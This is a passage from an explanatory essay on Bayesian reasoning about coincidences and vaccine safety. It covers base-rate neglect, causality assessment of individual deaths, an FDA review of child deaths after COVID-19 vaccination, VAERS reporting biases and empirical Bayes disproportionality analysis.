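Two more experiments tested whether people's sense of how big a coincidence is follows the likelihood ratio. In the first, 93 undergraduates imagined meeting groups of people and rated, from 1 to 10, how big a coincidence their birthdays were. They gave four people born on 3 August a higher rating than four born on the 17th of different months, and gave those a higher rating than four born on different days in January. The model gives the same order, because a pattern that allows only one date makes that date much more probable than a pattern that allows 31 does.

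Across 14 sets of dates, the rank correlation between people's coincidence ratings and the model's likelihood ratios was 0.92. It fell to 0.12 when Griffiths removed the part of the model that accounts for how many dates a pattern allows. People rated longer lists of unrelated dates as more of a coincidence, but the model predicted the opposite. In a follow-up survey of 73 students, 23 pointed out that those dates were suspiciously evenly spread over the year.

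In the other experiment, 235 undergraduates looked at 12 maps of points representing German bombs that fell on London in the Second World War. Many Londoners had believed that the bombs fell in clusters. In 1946 R. D. Clarke divided 144 square miles of south London into small squares and found that the number of bombs per square followed a Poisson distribution, as it would if the 537 bombs there had fallen at random. The students knew that bombs were equally likely to fall anywhere and rated how big a coincidence each map was. The rank correlation between their ratings and the likelihood ratios was 0.97.

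These correlations are strong, but they measure only how well the model predicts the order of the ratings. To match their size as well, Griffiths had to raise the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to a power, which was 0.32 for the bombs. With that power, squaring a likelihood ratio raises the predicted rating by only about a quarter. A person could therefore rank every death after vaccination correctly from least to most suspicious and still treat a likelihood ratio of 1.5 as if it were 15.

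Griffiths concludes that people judge the evidence well, and that those who draw false conclusions from coincidences do so because they give strange hypotheses too high a prior. He suggests that this habit may be left over from childhood. Small children are justified in being conspiracy theorists, he writes, because an inscrutable and all-powerful organisation really does run their world. The experiments support his claim about evidence better than his claim about priors, because they didn't compare anyone's prior with a correct one, and there is no agreed correct prior for psychic powers.

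### Base rates printed on the page

Other experiments tell people the prior, so their answers can be compared with the correct one. In 1978 Ward Casscells and two colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test comes up positive in 5% of healthy people. If the test never misses a case, 1,000 people include 1 sick person who tests positive and about 50 healthy people who do, so the chance is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and 27 said 95%.

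The 27 ignored the base rate of 1 in 1,000, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. They also mistook the share of healthy people who test negative for the chance that a person who tests positive is sick, a confusion that occurs in criminal trials too.

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that the wording of a probability problem makes a large difference to how well people solve it. They gave 60 students a series of such problems. In one, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram comes up positive for 80% of the women who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Another version of the problem described 1,000 women, of whom 10 have cancer. Eight of the 10 test positive, as do 95 of the other 990. A woman who tests positive therefore has an 8 in 103 chance of having cancer, or about 8%. The students reasoned correctly 16% of the time with percentages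 and 46% of the time with counts.

Counts like these, all taken from one imagined group, are called natural frequencies. They make the problem easier because the 8 and the 95 already reflect the base rate, so nobody has to remember to multiply by it. Arbital's 18 sick and 24 healthy patients worked the same way.

Even with natural frequencies, people get most of the problems wrong. When McDowell and Jacobs pooled the studies in 2017, people got about 4% right with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies.

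The Stanford students seemed to avoid these failures and combine priors and evidence well. Griffiths suggests that they used priors they had built up over a lifetime, whereas the textbook problems supply a base rate that the reader has only just met. That is plausible, but his design could hardly have detected neglect of priors, because he inferred each student's prior from the answers. A student who gave too little weight to a strong prior would have appeared to hold a weaker one.

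Someone who hears of a death after vaccination is partly in both positions. They have an opinion about vaccines from long experience, but few people know how many 72-year-olds die in an ordinary week, and news stories rarely give the number.

### Reading the reports themselves

Anyone can read VAERS reports of individual deaths, and Scherer, Shaffer and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing Vaccine Acceptance*, hoped that reading them would reassure people by showing how few reports there were and how doubtful the vaccine's role was in many of them. They randomly assigned 1,230 people to three groups in an online experiment on Gardasil, a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV). One group read the information sheet on Gardasil from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Another read the sheet and a summary of the 31 deaths and disabilities reported for Gardasil in 2013. The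 third group read the sheet, the summary and the 31 reports themselves, and judged for each report whether the vaccine had caused the event.

| Group | Willingness to vaccinate a child (1 to 6) |
|---|---|
| Information sheet | 4.41 |
| Sheet and summary | 4.67 |
| Sheet, summary and the 31 reports | 3.93 |

The third group, which read the reports, was less willing to vaccinate than either of the others (p < 0.001), the opposite of the intended effect. It was also less inclined to believe that the CDC reports vaccine risks faithfully (p = 0.004). Its willingness to vaccinate was about 0.25 standard deviations lower than with the sheet alone and about 0.4 lower than with the summary. Scherer and colleagues (2016) later published the full study in *Vaccine*.

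According to Infection Control Today, Scherer said that willingness fell even though most participants thought the vaccine had caused few or none of the deaths, and concluded that stories can influence people who don't completely believe them. That may be right, but the average would also fall by half a point if a quarter of the readers, those who did blame the vaccine, dropped by two points and the rest did not change.

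Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, we can be confident that reading the reports caused the drop. It is harder to say whether the drop was a mistake. The second group already knew that there were 31 events, so the reports added only details, but details can greatly change a likelihood ratio in either direction, as the cause of death did for the clot. The right response depends on what the reports contained and on how many such events would have happened to vaccinated people anyway. The experiment had no correct answer to compare responses with, as Casscells had. Researchers could create one by writing fictional reports at a known base rate, with and without a known vaccine effect, and measuring how much readers change their judgments in each case.

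Participants who already disliked vaccines were more likely to blame Gardasil for the events (the correlation between favourable attitudes and blame was −0.39). Scherer and colleagues suggest that existing attitudes shaped how people read the reports. Bayes' theorem requires this up to a point, since the odds that a vaccine caused a particular death depend partly on how likely it was beforehand to cause such deaths. But a reader who attributes ten of the events to the vaccine because they distrust it, and then treats those ten as fresh evidence that it is dangerous, would wrongly count the same distrust twice.

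## Judging a single death

Someone who reads a report of one death wants to know whether the vaccine caused it. The calculation starts from a prior, which is the share of all such deaths that the vaccine causes. In the earlier example, the imaginary vaccine raised the number of deaths in a week among 100,000 frail people from about 96 to 97. It therefore caused about 1 of the 97, and the probability that it caused any particular one is about 1%. Among healthy people, whose base rate is 1.9 in 100,000, the probability is 34%. With b for the base rate and v for the extra risk, the formula is

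P(the vaccine caused this death) = v / (b + v)

which is the excess risk divided by the total risk. The same two numbers gave the likelihood ratio for the general question, 1 + v/b. A death with a ratio of R on the general question has a prior of 1 − 1/R on the individual one, so a death from the rare clot, with a ratio of 101, starts at 99%.

The 34% applies only for someone who accepts that the vaccine kills 1 in 100,000. For the sceptic in the earlier example, who reached odds of 1.5 to 1,000 on hearing of the healthy person's death, the probability that the vaccine killed this person is about 1 in 1,900. Two people can therefore agree on every medical detail of a death and still disagree greatly about its cause, because they disagree about the vaccine.

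The formula can also give too low an answer. If a vaccine makes some people die two days earlier than they otherwise would have, but still in the same week, it causes those deaths without changing the week's total, so the excess is zero. As long as the vaccine prevents no deaths during the week, v / (b + v) is a minimum.

### Multiplying in the details

In the 1980s the statistician David Lane and several specialists in drug safety developed a Bayesian method of causality assessment. The assessor converts the prior to odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each detail of the case, such as the patient's history, the timing, the symptoms and the test results. For drugs, the assessor can also include ratios for what happened when the patient stopped or restarted the drug, but these don't help in assessing a death after an injection.

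Suppose a healthy person dies on the second day after the injection. They had a fever the night before, and the autopsy finds a badly narrowed coronary artery. The figures in the table are invented.

| Detail | Probability if the vaccine caused the death | Probability if something else did | Likelihood ratio | Probability so far that the vaccine caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 34% |
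| Death on the second of seven days | 1 in 2 | 1 in 7 | 3.5 | 65% |
| Fever the night before | 60% | 30% | 2 | 79% |
| Narrowed coronary artery | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | 31% |

For the fever, the right comparison is with vaccinated people who died of something else, because many vaccines cause a fever and no further harm. An assessor could easily use the rate on an ordinary night instead, perhaps 2%, and get a ratio of 30, which is too high. The 30% should also be specific to people who died on the second day, since fevers come soon after the injection and the timing is already in the calculation.

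The narrowed artery greatly lowers the probability that the vaccine caused the death, because narrowed arteries are eight times as common among people who die of ordinary causes as among people the vaccine would kill. The probability stays above zero because the vaccine would also kill some people who happened to have narrowed arteries. For a frail person with the same three details, the probability is about 0.9%.

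Nobody knows most of these figures for a real vaccine, which is the usual complaint about the method. But an assessor who refuses to write down numbers still has to weigh the artery against the timing, and a colleague can dispute a written number more easily than an impression.

### Categories in place of numbers

Most drug-safety offices sort cases into categories instead. A widely used scheme comes from the WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC). A "probable" link needs reasonable timing and no likely alternative explanation. A "possible" link needs reasonable timing, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event. An "unlikely" link has improbable timing and a plausible alternative explanation. A "certain" link must meet much stricter requirements, including a plausible response to stopping the drug and, if necessary, the same reaction when the patient takes it again.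 Cases with too little information are "conditional" if more may arrive and "unassessable" if it won't.

These criteria leave out the base rate. If a 13-year-old and a 93-year-old both die three days after an injection, and a disease could explain either death, both deaths count as "possible", even though the priors could differ by a factor of hundreds.

The WHO's 2019 manual has a separate algorithm for events after immunisation. Assessors first look for strong evidence of another cause, and if they find it, they class the event as coincidental. Otherwise they ask whether research has already linked this vaccine to this kind of event, and whether the event fell within the risk window. If both answers are yes, they class the event as consistent with a vaccine reaction. The remaining cases go through further questions, and many end up as indeterminate or unclassifiable.

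In 2018 Jacob Puliyel and Pathik Naik objected that the algorithm cannot attribute a death to a reaction that nobody has established yet. The first deaths from a new reaction would all count as coincidental or unclassifiable, so they would be missing from the evidence that might establish it. In Bayesian terms, the algorithm gives an unknown reaction a prior of zero, which no likelihood ratio can change.

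The reply is that the algorithm is for the individual question, and that population studies have to settle the general one. Assessors can class an event with suggestive timing but no established link as indeterminate, and the manual treats such events as possible signals to investigate further. Bayes' theorem partly supports this reply, since the sceptic above ended at 1 in 1,900 after a single death. But the reply doesn't cover a new reaction in people who also had another plausible cause of death. The algorithm's first question excludes those cases before they can be classed as indeterminate, so anyone looking for a new reaction has to count the "coincidental" deaths as well.

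### The FDA's review of 96 children

The best-documented recent example of these methods is an FDA staff review, dated 5 December 2025, of US deaths under the age of 18 reported to VAERS after COVID-19 vaccination. US senator Johnson made it public by enclosing it with a letter to the health secretary in May 2026 (Johnson, 2026). Medical officers discussed each of the 96 deaths, consulted a paediatric cardiologist about the cardiac deaths, and agreed on a WHO-UMC category for each case.

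| Category | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Certain | 0 |
| Probable | 2 |
| Possible | 5 |
| Unlikely | 62 |
| Unassessable | 27 |

We can learn very little from the fact that no deaths were rated "certain". Nobody can withdraw an injection, or repeat it in a child who has died, so reviewers would hardly ever give that rating even if the vaccine had killed many of these children.

The seven probable and possible cases were five boys and two girls aged 7 to 16, who had all received Pfizer's vaccine. Five had myocarditis, which was already a known risk. The other two had a damaged heart muscle without myocarditis and a fatal arrhythmia. Neither is an established risk of the vaccine, so under the WHO algorithm those two cases could not have counted as established vaccine reactions.

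The reviewers wrote that they do not normally assign causes to individual VAERS reports, and that no method of doing so has proved reliable and reproducible. They still recommended adding fatal myocarditis to the labels of both mRNA vaccines (Pfizer's and Moderna's). These positions are consistent because several uncertain cases can together be good evidence that the vaccines can cause fatal myocarditis, even if nobody can say which of the deaths they caused. Five deaths, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, together multiply the odds by 32, although accounting for the vaccinated children who survived lowers the odds again.

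The staff also compared the deaths with the roughly 138 million doses distributed in the United States for children under 12. But six of the seven children were 13 or older, so that figure is relevant to only one of the deaths. It is also a count of doses distributed rather than injected.

### Ten deaths or seven

A week before the date on the review, Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA centre that regulates vaccines, told his staff that COVID-19 vaccines had killed children. His memo, *Deaths in children due to COVID-19 vaccines and CBER's path forward* (Prasad, 2025), attributed "at least 10" of the 96 deaths to the vaccines, based on an earlier count by the same staff. In a second letter, from June, Johnson (2026) reported that staff had first found ten deaths probably or possibly connected to the vaccine, and that by 5 December they had moved three of them to "unlikely" or "unassessable".

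Prasad argued that "certain", "probable" and "possible" all broadly count as related to the product. He also called the staff's coding conservative because, in his view, they did not attribute ambiguous cases to the vaccine. He thought that doctors and families had never reported many other deaths.

Jake Scott, an infectious-disease physician, disagreed in *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion piece for CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. He pointed out that "possible" means more than one explanation fits, so counting every possible case as a vaccine death misreads the scheme. He also thought the staff had leaned towards including ambiguous cases, since all five possible cases had a documented alternative explanation.

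If there is roughly an 80% chance that the vaccine caused a "probable" case and a 50% chance that it caused a "possible" one, which is generous if other explanations are only "equally likely", we would expect the vaccine to have caused about 4 of the seven deaths. If two of the original ten were probable and eight possible, we would expect it to have caused about 5.6 of them, and the chance that it caused all ten is about 1 in 400 if the cases are independent. With a 20% chance for each "possible" case, the expected number among the seven is 2.6.

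Prasad has a point about the other 89, because "unlikely" and "unassessable" do not mean zero. If the chance is 1% for each unlikely case and 5% for each unassessable one, they add about 2 deaths, which still leaves the total nearer 6 than 10. Moving three cases out of the "possible" group changes the total by 1.5 at most, so whether that group has ten cases or seven matters less than the probability assigned to "possible".

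The scheme's wording supports Prasad's charge of conservative coding more than Scott allows. Under that wording, a death should be coded "unlikely" only if it has both improbable timing and another explanation. A death with reasonable timing and another explanation is "possible". Yet the staff coded several deaths within days of an injection as "unlikely", including suicides and blood clots in the lungs. They were probably right to depart from the wording, because otherwise nearly every death in the first week would be "possible" and the category would be useless. But they did so using a prior that isn't in the scheme.

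In *New Information Disclosed*, Tracy Beth Hoeg (2026) asked why the staff had revised their count after Prasad's memo and whether anyone had pressured them. Hoeg had been an adviser to the FDA commissioner and had presented a number of these deaths to colleagues in 2025, before the review. She objected in particular to the removal of two children from the count, an 8-year-old girl with myocarditis and a 15-year-old boy who drowned.

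No explanation of the change has been published, but the final document has traces of it. The heading of its first appendix still gives the number of possible cases as eight, while the table of contents gives six and the text gives five. One passage gives the onset of symptoms among the seven children as 1 to 26 days, although the last fell ill on day 15. The 8-year-old fell ill on day 26, so hers was probably among the last cases removed. The third child may have been a 12-year-old girl with myocarditis who died four days after her second dose, because the reviewers recorded long deliberation and disagreement about her before settling on "unassessable".

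Pressure could have biased the count in either direction, and the reviewers could not judge blind because they knew every child had received the vaccine. To test them, someone could mix in the records of children who died without having had the vaccine, give each an invented vaccination date, and see how many the reviewers classify as "possible". If they classified about 5 in every 96 of these deaths that way, the five possible cases in the real review would be no evidence against the vaccine.

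### Evidence from patients who reached hospital

Scott also argues that the literature shows myocarditis after vaccination to be usually mild. One study of 333 young patients at 38 US hospitals found no cardiac deaths, and a French study of 558 patients found no deaths in hospital. This is good evidence about patients who reach hospital, but neither study could include a teenager who died in bed. At least five of the seven children in the FDA review died or went into cardiac arrest before reaching a hospital. If the only deaths a vaccine caused were sudden deaths at home, the hospital figures would look the same.

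### Timing, a bacterium and a virus

Likelihood ratios make the details of the disputed cases easier to weigh. One of the two "probable" cases was a 7-year-old boy who fell ill 12 days after his first dose and died of myocarditis two days later. The laboratory found none of the viruses it tested for. The only reason the reviewers gave for calling his case probable was that day 12 lay within the known risk window.

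That treats every day in the window as equally strong evidence. If 90% of vaccine-caused cases begin in the first week and 10% in the second, while unrelated cases fall evenly across the two weeks, an onset in the second week has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, which is 5 to 1 against the vaccine as the cause. The prior is also low at his age, since a study of 5.1 million English children, which Scott cites, found no excess myocarditis between ages 5 and 11. The negative tests make the vaccine a more likely cause, but the laboratory warned that they could not rule out an infection. Calling the vaccine the "probable" cause of this boy's death may be too strong.

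The same reasoning applies to the 8-year-old girl whose case Hoeg wanted to keep. The reviewers noted that she died more than 28 days after vaccination, and Hoeg replied that her symptoms began before day 28. They began on day 26, far from when most vaccine-caused cases begin, so it makes little difference which side of a 28-day cutoff her case falls on. Her death certificate also listed the COVID-19 virus as a contributing factor.

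The other "probable" case was a 13-year-old boy who died three days after his second dose. Pathologists at the CDC found the bacterium *Clostridium septicum* in many of his organs and concluded that he had died of blood poisoning. James Gill, who had published the case with colleagues, replied that the bacteria had grown in the two days between death and autopsy, which he said forensic pathologists see routinely. If a fraction f of bodies at that stage have such bacteria in their organs, finding them favours blood poisoning by a likelihood ratio of at most 1/f. That limit is 2 if half of bodies have them and 50 if 1 in 50 do. The FDA's reviewers thought Gill's explanation more likely but did not give a figure for f.

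Gill and the CDC also disagreed about a 16-year-old boy who died four days after his second dose. The CDC found DNA from parvovirus B19, a common virus that can cause myocarditis, in his heart. The reviewers called his case "possible", partly because of the virus. They put a 13-year-old girl whose heart also contained the virus in the same category.

Gill told a journalist, in an interview that Hoeg quotes, that parvovirus turns up in the tissues of about half the population, often years after infection. He compared ruling out the vaccine on that ground to ruling it out for everyone with blue eyes. If the virus is in half of all hearts and in the heart of everyone it kills, then finding it favours parvovirus over the vaccine by only 1/0.5, or 2 to 1. This is weak evidence for parvovirus, but still evidence, so "incidental" is slightly too strong. The FDA's cardiologist accurately described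 the finding as neither incidental nor diagnostic.

The true share of teenagers who carry the virus in their hearts could well be lower than half. The reviewers wrote that autopsies can find the virus in hearts without myocarditis, but they did not say how often. They did say that up to 50% of adolescents have antibodies to it, which show past infection. A child who has never been infected can't carry the virus's DNA in the heart, so the share is unlikely to be much above half. If it is a quarter, the ratio could reach 4, and if it is a tenth, 10. Hoeg herself suspects that fewer children than adults carry the virus in their hearts. If she is right, the finding is stronger evidence against the vaccine as the cause than Gill's figure implies.

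Even so, the prior odds affect the answer more than the virus test does. Suppose 1 healthy teenager in a million dies of parvovirus myocarditis each year, which is about 1 in 91 million over any four days. If the vaccine kills 1 teenage boy in 10 million by myocarditis within four days of the second dose, the odds before the virus test are about 9 to 1 that the vaccine was the cause. A likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of parvovirus reduces them to about 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82% for the vaccine. If the vaccine kills only 1 in a billion, the same case and test result give a probability of 4%, yet the vaccine could be called a "possible" cause at either probability.

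A test for active infection would give stronger evidence. The reviewers mention antibody tests and a method for detecting viral activity in particular cells. If such a test were positive in 90% of parvovirus deaths and 2% of other deaths, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 45.

Gill relies more on how the heart looked under the microscope. He and his colleagues saw damage like that from a surge of adrenaline, separate from the patches of inflammation, and wrote that viral myocarditis does not look like this. Hoeg finds this convincing, and it could be strong evidence if vaccine-caused cases often look this way and viral ones almost never do. With so few autopsies, nobody knows either frequency. In the similar case of a 15-year-old boy, the FDA's cardiologist thought the cardiac arrest itself had caused this kind of damage. If cardiac arrest does cause it, the damage would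 appear whatever had stopped the heart, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

### When an unrelated cause may be a link in the chain

The 15-year-old drowned six days after his second dose. He jumped from a rope swing into a pond, came up laughing, started swimming underwater towards the shore and did not surface again. The autopsy found small patches of inflammation in his heart, and the medical examiner thought he had most likely lost consciousness because of an irregular heartbeat from myocarditis. A second group of heart specialists disagreed. They found two very small patches, wrote that 20% of autopsies on drowning victims show such patches, often larger ones, and saw signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle that can cause sudden death. The FDA's staff classed the case as unlikely.

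Unlike a lightning strike, drowning would be more likely if a vaccine disturbed the heart's rhythm. The size of that effect depends on how often the disturbance happens in the water. Suppose 1 teenage boy in 2 million drowns in an ordinary week, the vaccine stops the heart of 1 in a million, and 1 in 50 of those is in the water at the time. The vaccine then adds 0.02 drownings per million boys to a base rate of 0.5, so the prior probability that it caused a given drowning is about 4%.

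If 20% of drowning victims have patches of inflammation anyway, the likelihood ratio in favour of vaccine myocarditis is at most 1/0.2, or 5, which would raise the 4% probability only to about 17%. The ratio is that high only if every heart stopped by the vaccine would look like this one. If 4 in 5 such hearts showed heavier inflammation instead, the ratio would be 1 and the patches would not be evidence either way. The thickened heart muscle makes the vaccine a less likely cause. So "unlikely" is a fair label, and Hoeg is also right that the vaccine remains a possible contributor.

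For any accident, the question is whether the vaccine could have changed the chance of whatever came just before it, such as a faint or a seizure. In one of several such deaths in the review, a 12-year-old girl with epilepsy drowned in the bath 34 days after a dose, and the autopsy attributed her death to epilepsy. In another, a 16-year-old girl collapsed over an empty bathtub the morning after her second dose, with bruises on her face consistent with a fall. Without a full autopsy, the reviewers could not say why she had collapsed and called the case unassessable.

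An older disease can hide a link in the same way. A 15-year-old boy with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, who had not been taking his heart medicine, collapsed while playing football four days after his second dose. The disease takes years to develop, so the vaccine can't have caused it, but that doesn't rule out the vaccine triggering the final arrhythmia. The reviewers' answer of "unlikely" is reasonable because the disease, the missed medicine and the exercise explain the death well without the vaccine.

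The staff used the same argument for three teenage girls who died of clots in the lungs within about two weeks of a first dose and had risk factors such as obesity or the contraceptive pill. As with frailty in the earlier example, a risk factor lowers the prior only if the vaccine adds the same risk for everyone rather than multiplying existing risks. The better reason for "unlikely", which the reviewers also give, is that several large population studies found no link between mRNA vaccines and such clots.

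At least four boys in the review, aged 14 to 17, died by suicide between four and eight days after a dose. The reviewers classed all four deaths as unlikely to be caused by the vaccine because of "alternative etiology" or the high rate of mental illness in adolescents, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 9.5% of US students had attempted suicide. The survey is relevant because it shows that the base rate is high. "Alternative etiology", meaning another cause, is less helpful, because suicide itself has causes, and some medicines raise the risk of suicidal thoughts in young people. The ratio is close to 1 because there is no good reason to think this vaccine raises that risk. Four deaths so soon after vaccination would be striking in a complete count, but people are more likely to report a death that closely follows an injection.

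Most of the other "unlikely" deaths are easier to judge. In one, a girl had Marfan syndrome, which weakens the large arteries, and her aorta tore 211 days after her second dose. In another, a boy with advanced cancer died of COVID-19 pneumonia 134 days after vaccination. For deaths like these, an assessor who looked only at the date would reach practically the same answer as one who wrote down every ratio.

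### Deaths at 18 to 24

FDA staff also reviewed deaths among young adults, in a memo dated 10 February 2026 that Johnson released in November. They examined 88 reports and classed three as possibly related to the vaccine. According to the senator's press release (Raflik, 2026, *Chairman Johnson Releases Internal FDA Memo on COVID-19 Vaccine Deaths*), these were women aged 19, 20 and 21 who had received a second dose and then died with myocarditis. The memo was supposed to cover ages 18 to 24, but in March an FDA official noticed that it had left out the 24-year-olds, so the count may be incomplete.

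All three were women, which is odd because myocarditis after mRNA vaccination is most common in young men. If women made up 1 in 5 of the vaccine-caused cases at these ages and 2 in 5 of the others, each woman's sex would have a likelihood ratio of 0.5. Together, the three would have a ratio of 1/8, meaning that three women would be one-eighth as likely if the vaccine caused all of the deaths as if it caused none. Fatal cases may not follow the same pattern as mild ones, and the autopsy findings could easily outweigh a ratio of that size. But the patient's sex is still evidence, and the WHO-UMC criteria don't include it.

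## Databases of reported events

The FDA's reviewers could judge only deaths reported to VAERS, which the agency runs jointly with the CDC. Anyone can report an event, but manufacturers must report every event they learn of. Health workers who gave COVID-19 vaccines had to report deaths regardless of cause. When a report describes a death, a contractor asks for the medical records, the death certificate and any autopsy report.

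*Is the US's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System broken?*, Block's 2023 investigation for *The BMJ*, found that the system has two databases. The public one holds only first reports. Corrections go into a private one, which officials say protects patients' confidentiality. One doctor reported that a 7-year-old boy had a cardiac arrest after vaccination. The boy later died, but the public entry still listed him as a hospital patient. Anyone who counts deaths in the public database will therefore miss some and find others listed under diagnoses that doctors have since changed.

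VAERS received nearly 60,000 reports a year before the pandemic and about a million in 2021. When React19, a group for people with long illnesses after vaccination, looked for 126 of its members' reports in the public database, about a third were missing.

### What a report is worth

A report to VAERS requires two things to happen: a person dies, and somebody reports it. Let u be the chance that somebody reports a coincident death, and c the chance that somebody reports a death the vaccine caused. With b for the base rate and v for the extra risk, as before, the likelihood ratio for a report that a particular recipient died is

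(b × u + v × c) / (b × u) = 1 + (v / b) × (c / u)

If people report caused and coincidental deaths equally often, c/u is 1 and the report has the same likelihood ratio as the death itself, which was 1.5 for the healthy person in the earlier example. If they are five times as likely to report a caused death, the likelihood ratio is 3.6. If they are one-fifth as likely, it is 1.1.

Doctors are quick to report a reaction they recognise, or one that is very odd. US regulators paused Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine in April 2021 after six reports of an unusual clot combined with a low platelet count. Doctors are less likely to report a new reaction that looks like ordinary illness. "If something hasn't been heard of before, it tends to be ignored," Ralph Edwards, a former director of the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, told Block. An emergency doctor told her that the FDA does not list a reaction because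 doctors are not reporting it, and doctors do not report it because the FDA has not listed it.

An analyst also needs to know u and c themselves to interpret a count of reports. Suppose 10 million healthy people have the imaginary vaccine, and VAERS receives 50 reports of deaths in the following week. About 192 of them would die that week if the vaccine is harmless, and about 292 if it kills 1 in 100,000. If people report 25% of all deaths, we should expect 48 reports for a harmless vaccine and 73 for a harmful one, so 50 reports favour the harmless one by roughly 50 to 1. If people report 17%, we should expect 33 and 50, and the same count favours the harmful one by roughly 50 to 1. Nobody knows the reporting rate to within a few percentage points.

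### Deaths within two days

In May 2026 Johnson wrote to the health secretary that VAERS held 39,077 reports of deaths worldwide after COVID-19 vaccination, and that 9,329 of those people (23.9%) had died within two days. If deaths and reports were spread evenly over, say, 60 days, only 3.3% would fall in the first two days.

The table gives two ways to reach the real figure, for a group in which 1,000 people die on an ordinary day.

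| Scenario | Deaths in days 1–2 | Deaths in days 3–60 | Share that people report, days 1–2 | Share that people report, days 3–60 | Reports in days 1–2 | Reports in days 3–60 | Early share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless vaccine, even reporting | 2,000 | 58,000 | 2% | 2% | 40 | 1,160 | 3.3% |
| Harmful vaccine, even reporting | 18,200 | 58,000 | 2% | 2% | 364 | 1,160 | 23.9% |
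| Harmless vaccine, early deaths reported more | 2,000 | 58,000 | 18.2% | 2% | 364 | 1,160 | 23.9% |

The death rate may have been 9.1 times as high in the first two days, people may have been 9.1 times as likely to report a death in those days, or both may have risen about threefold. The factor would be 4.4 if the reports covered 30 days instead of 60, but it is always the same for the first two explanations because the number of reports is the number of deaths multiplied by the reporting rate. The 23.9% therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them. It is good evidence that the death rate or the reporting rate changes quickly after the injection, but not of which one changes.

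Other facts can distinguish the two explanations. A ninefold rise in deaths would be obvious in studies with known population sizes. Faster reporting would also affect events that the vaccine cannot cause, and there is some evidence that it did. In an interview with Undark (2025), the biostatistician Jeffrey Morris said that nearly every kind of event had far more reports in 2021 than before, including sunburn, pregnancy and broken bones. More doses explain part of that, but Americans get well over 100 million flu vaccinations in an ordinary year, so the extra doses can hardly explain most of a seventeenfold rise in reports. In the review of child deaths, four boys died by suicide between four and eight days after a dose, which also fits a reporting rate that falls quickly with time since the dose.

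Publicity also affects reporting. Ferner, Stevens and colleagues (2022) found in *Spontaneous Reporting to Regulatory Authorities of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions* that most reports of a rare clot in the brain's veins came after the reaction was in the news. Some of those clots will have been real effects that doctors had previously missed, so late reports still count. But a rise in reports after a news story is weak evidence of a rise in cases. Surveying people directly does not remove the problem. In *Applying causal inference and Bayesian statistics to understanding vaccine safety signals*, Tay, Dymock and colleagues (2024) simulated surveys of vaccinated people. The surveys produced false alarms when severe reactions were rare and people who had one were much more likely to respond.

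### Multiplying by a hundred

On television in May 2026, Johnson suggested multiplying the 39,000 reported deaths "by as much as 100 times", which would give up to 3.9 million. The factor comes from a report by Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, whose researchers wrote that fewer than 1% of adverse events after vaccination are reported to VAERS.

Under-reporting is real, and Johnson's more careful statement in the letter, that nobody knows how many people the vaccines injured or killed, is fair as far as VAERS goes. But the factor of 100 can't be applied to deaths, because it comes from an average over all kinds of reactions. IBTimes UK's *Fact Check* (2026) points out that the Harvard Pilgrim data are from 2006 to 2009 and cover 45 other vaccines, and that the researchers counted every possible reaction, including sore arms. Suppose 10,000 events consist of 9,990 mild reactions, of which people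 report 0.5%, and 10 deaths, of which they report 4. They have reported about 54 events in total, or about 0.5%. Multiplying the 4 reported deaths by 100 gives 400, when there were 10.

Even a correct factor would only give the number of people who died after vaccination, including those who died by coincidence. At the world's usual death rate of about 8 per 1,000 people a year, some 4 million people would die by chance within two weeks of one of the more than 13 billion doses given worldwide. A true count of 3.9 million deaths after vaccination would therefore be no reason to think that the vaccines had killed anyone.

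Heim (2026), who also checked the claim, cites a 2022 review that found 38 deaths possibly linked to vaccination among 8 billion doses. That number errs on the low side instead, because a review can include only deaths that somebody examined and wrote up. It is a minimum for suspicious deaths and a poor guide to the total.

### Comparing reports with other reports

VAERS does not record how many people had each vaccine. Analysts get round this by using the total number of reports for a vaccine as a stand-in for the number of people who had it, an approach called disproportionality analysis. Its simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR. If x of a vaccine's X reports mention an event, and y of the Y reports for the comparison vaccines do, then

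PRR = (x / X) / (y / Y)

The advantage is that some reporting biases cancel. If people are twice as likely to report any event after a new vaccine, x and X both double and the ratio stays the same. The ratio does change if publicity makes people report one kind of event more often.

The ratio can also mislead because it uses the total number of reports in place of the number of people vaccinated. Suppose 100 of a vaccine's 10,000 reports mention myocarditis, which is 1%. If the vaccine also causes sore arms and 10,000 more people report them, the share drops to 0.5% even though myocarditis is just as common as before. A harmless vaccine given mostly to people over 80 will also have a high PRR for death if the comparison vaccines go mostly to children.

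### Shrinking the small numbers

A proportional reporting ratio (PRR) based on very few reports is unreliable. If 0.1 reports of a rare event are expected by chance with a given vaccine, a single report gives a ratio of 10. A database with thousands of vaccine–event pairs will have many such ratios.

The statistician William DuMouchel developed the remedy that the FDA uses, called empirical Bayes. For each pair, let n be the number of reports, and let E be the number we would expect if the vaccine and the event had nothing to do with each other:

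E = (all reports for the vaccine) × (all reports of the event) / (all reports in the database)

The method treats n as a Poisson count with expected value λE, where λ is the true ratio for the pair. The prior for λ describes how much the ratio varies across all the pairs in the database. In the simplest version the prior is a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over positive numbers with two parameters, α and β. The posterior average of λ is then

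(α + n) / (β + E)

This is the ratio we would get after adding α imaginary reports to the real ones and β to the expected number. The additions change the ratio a lot when the counts are small and very little when they are large. In the table, α and β are both 2, an invented value, and the raw ratio n/E is always 10.

| Reports (n) | Expected (E) | Raw ratio | Shrunken ratio | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
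| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
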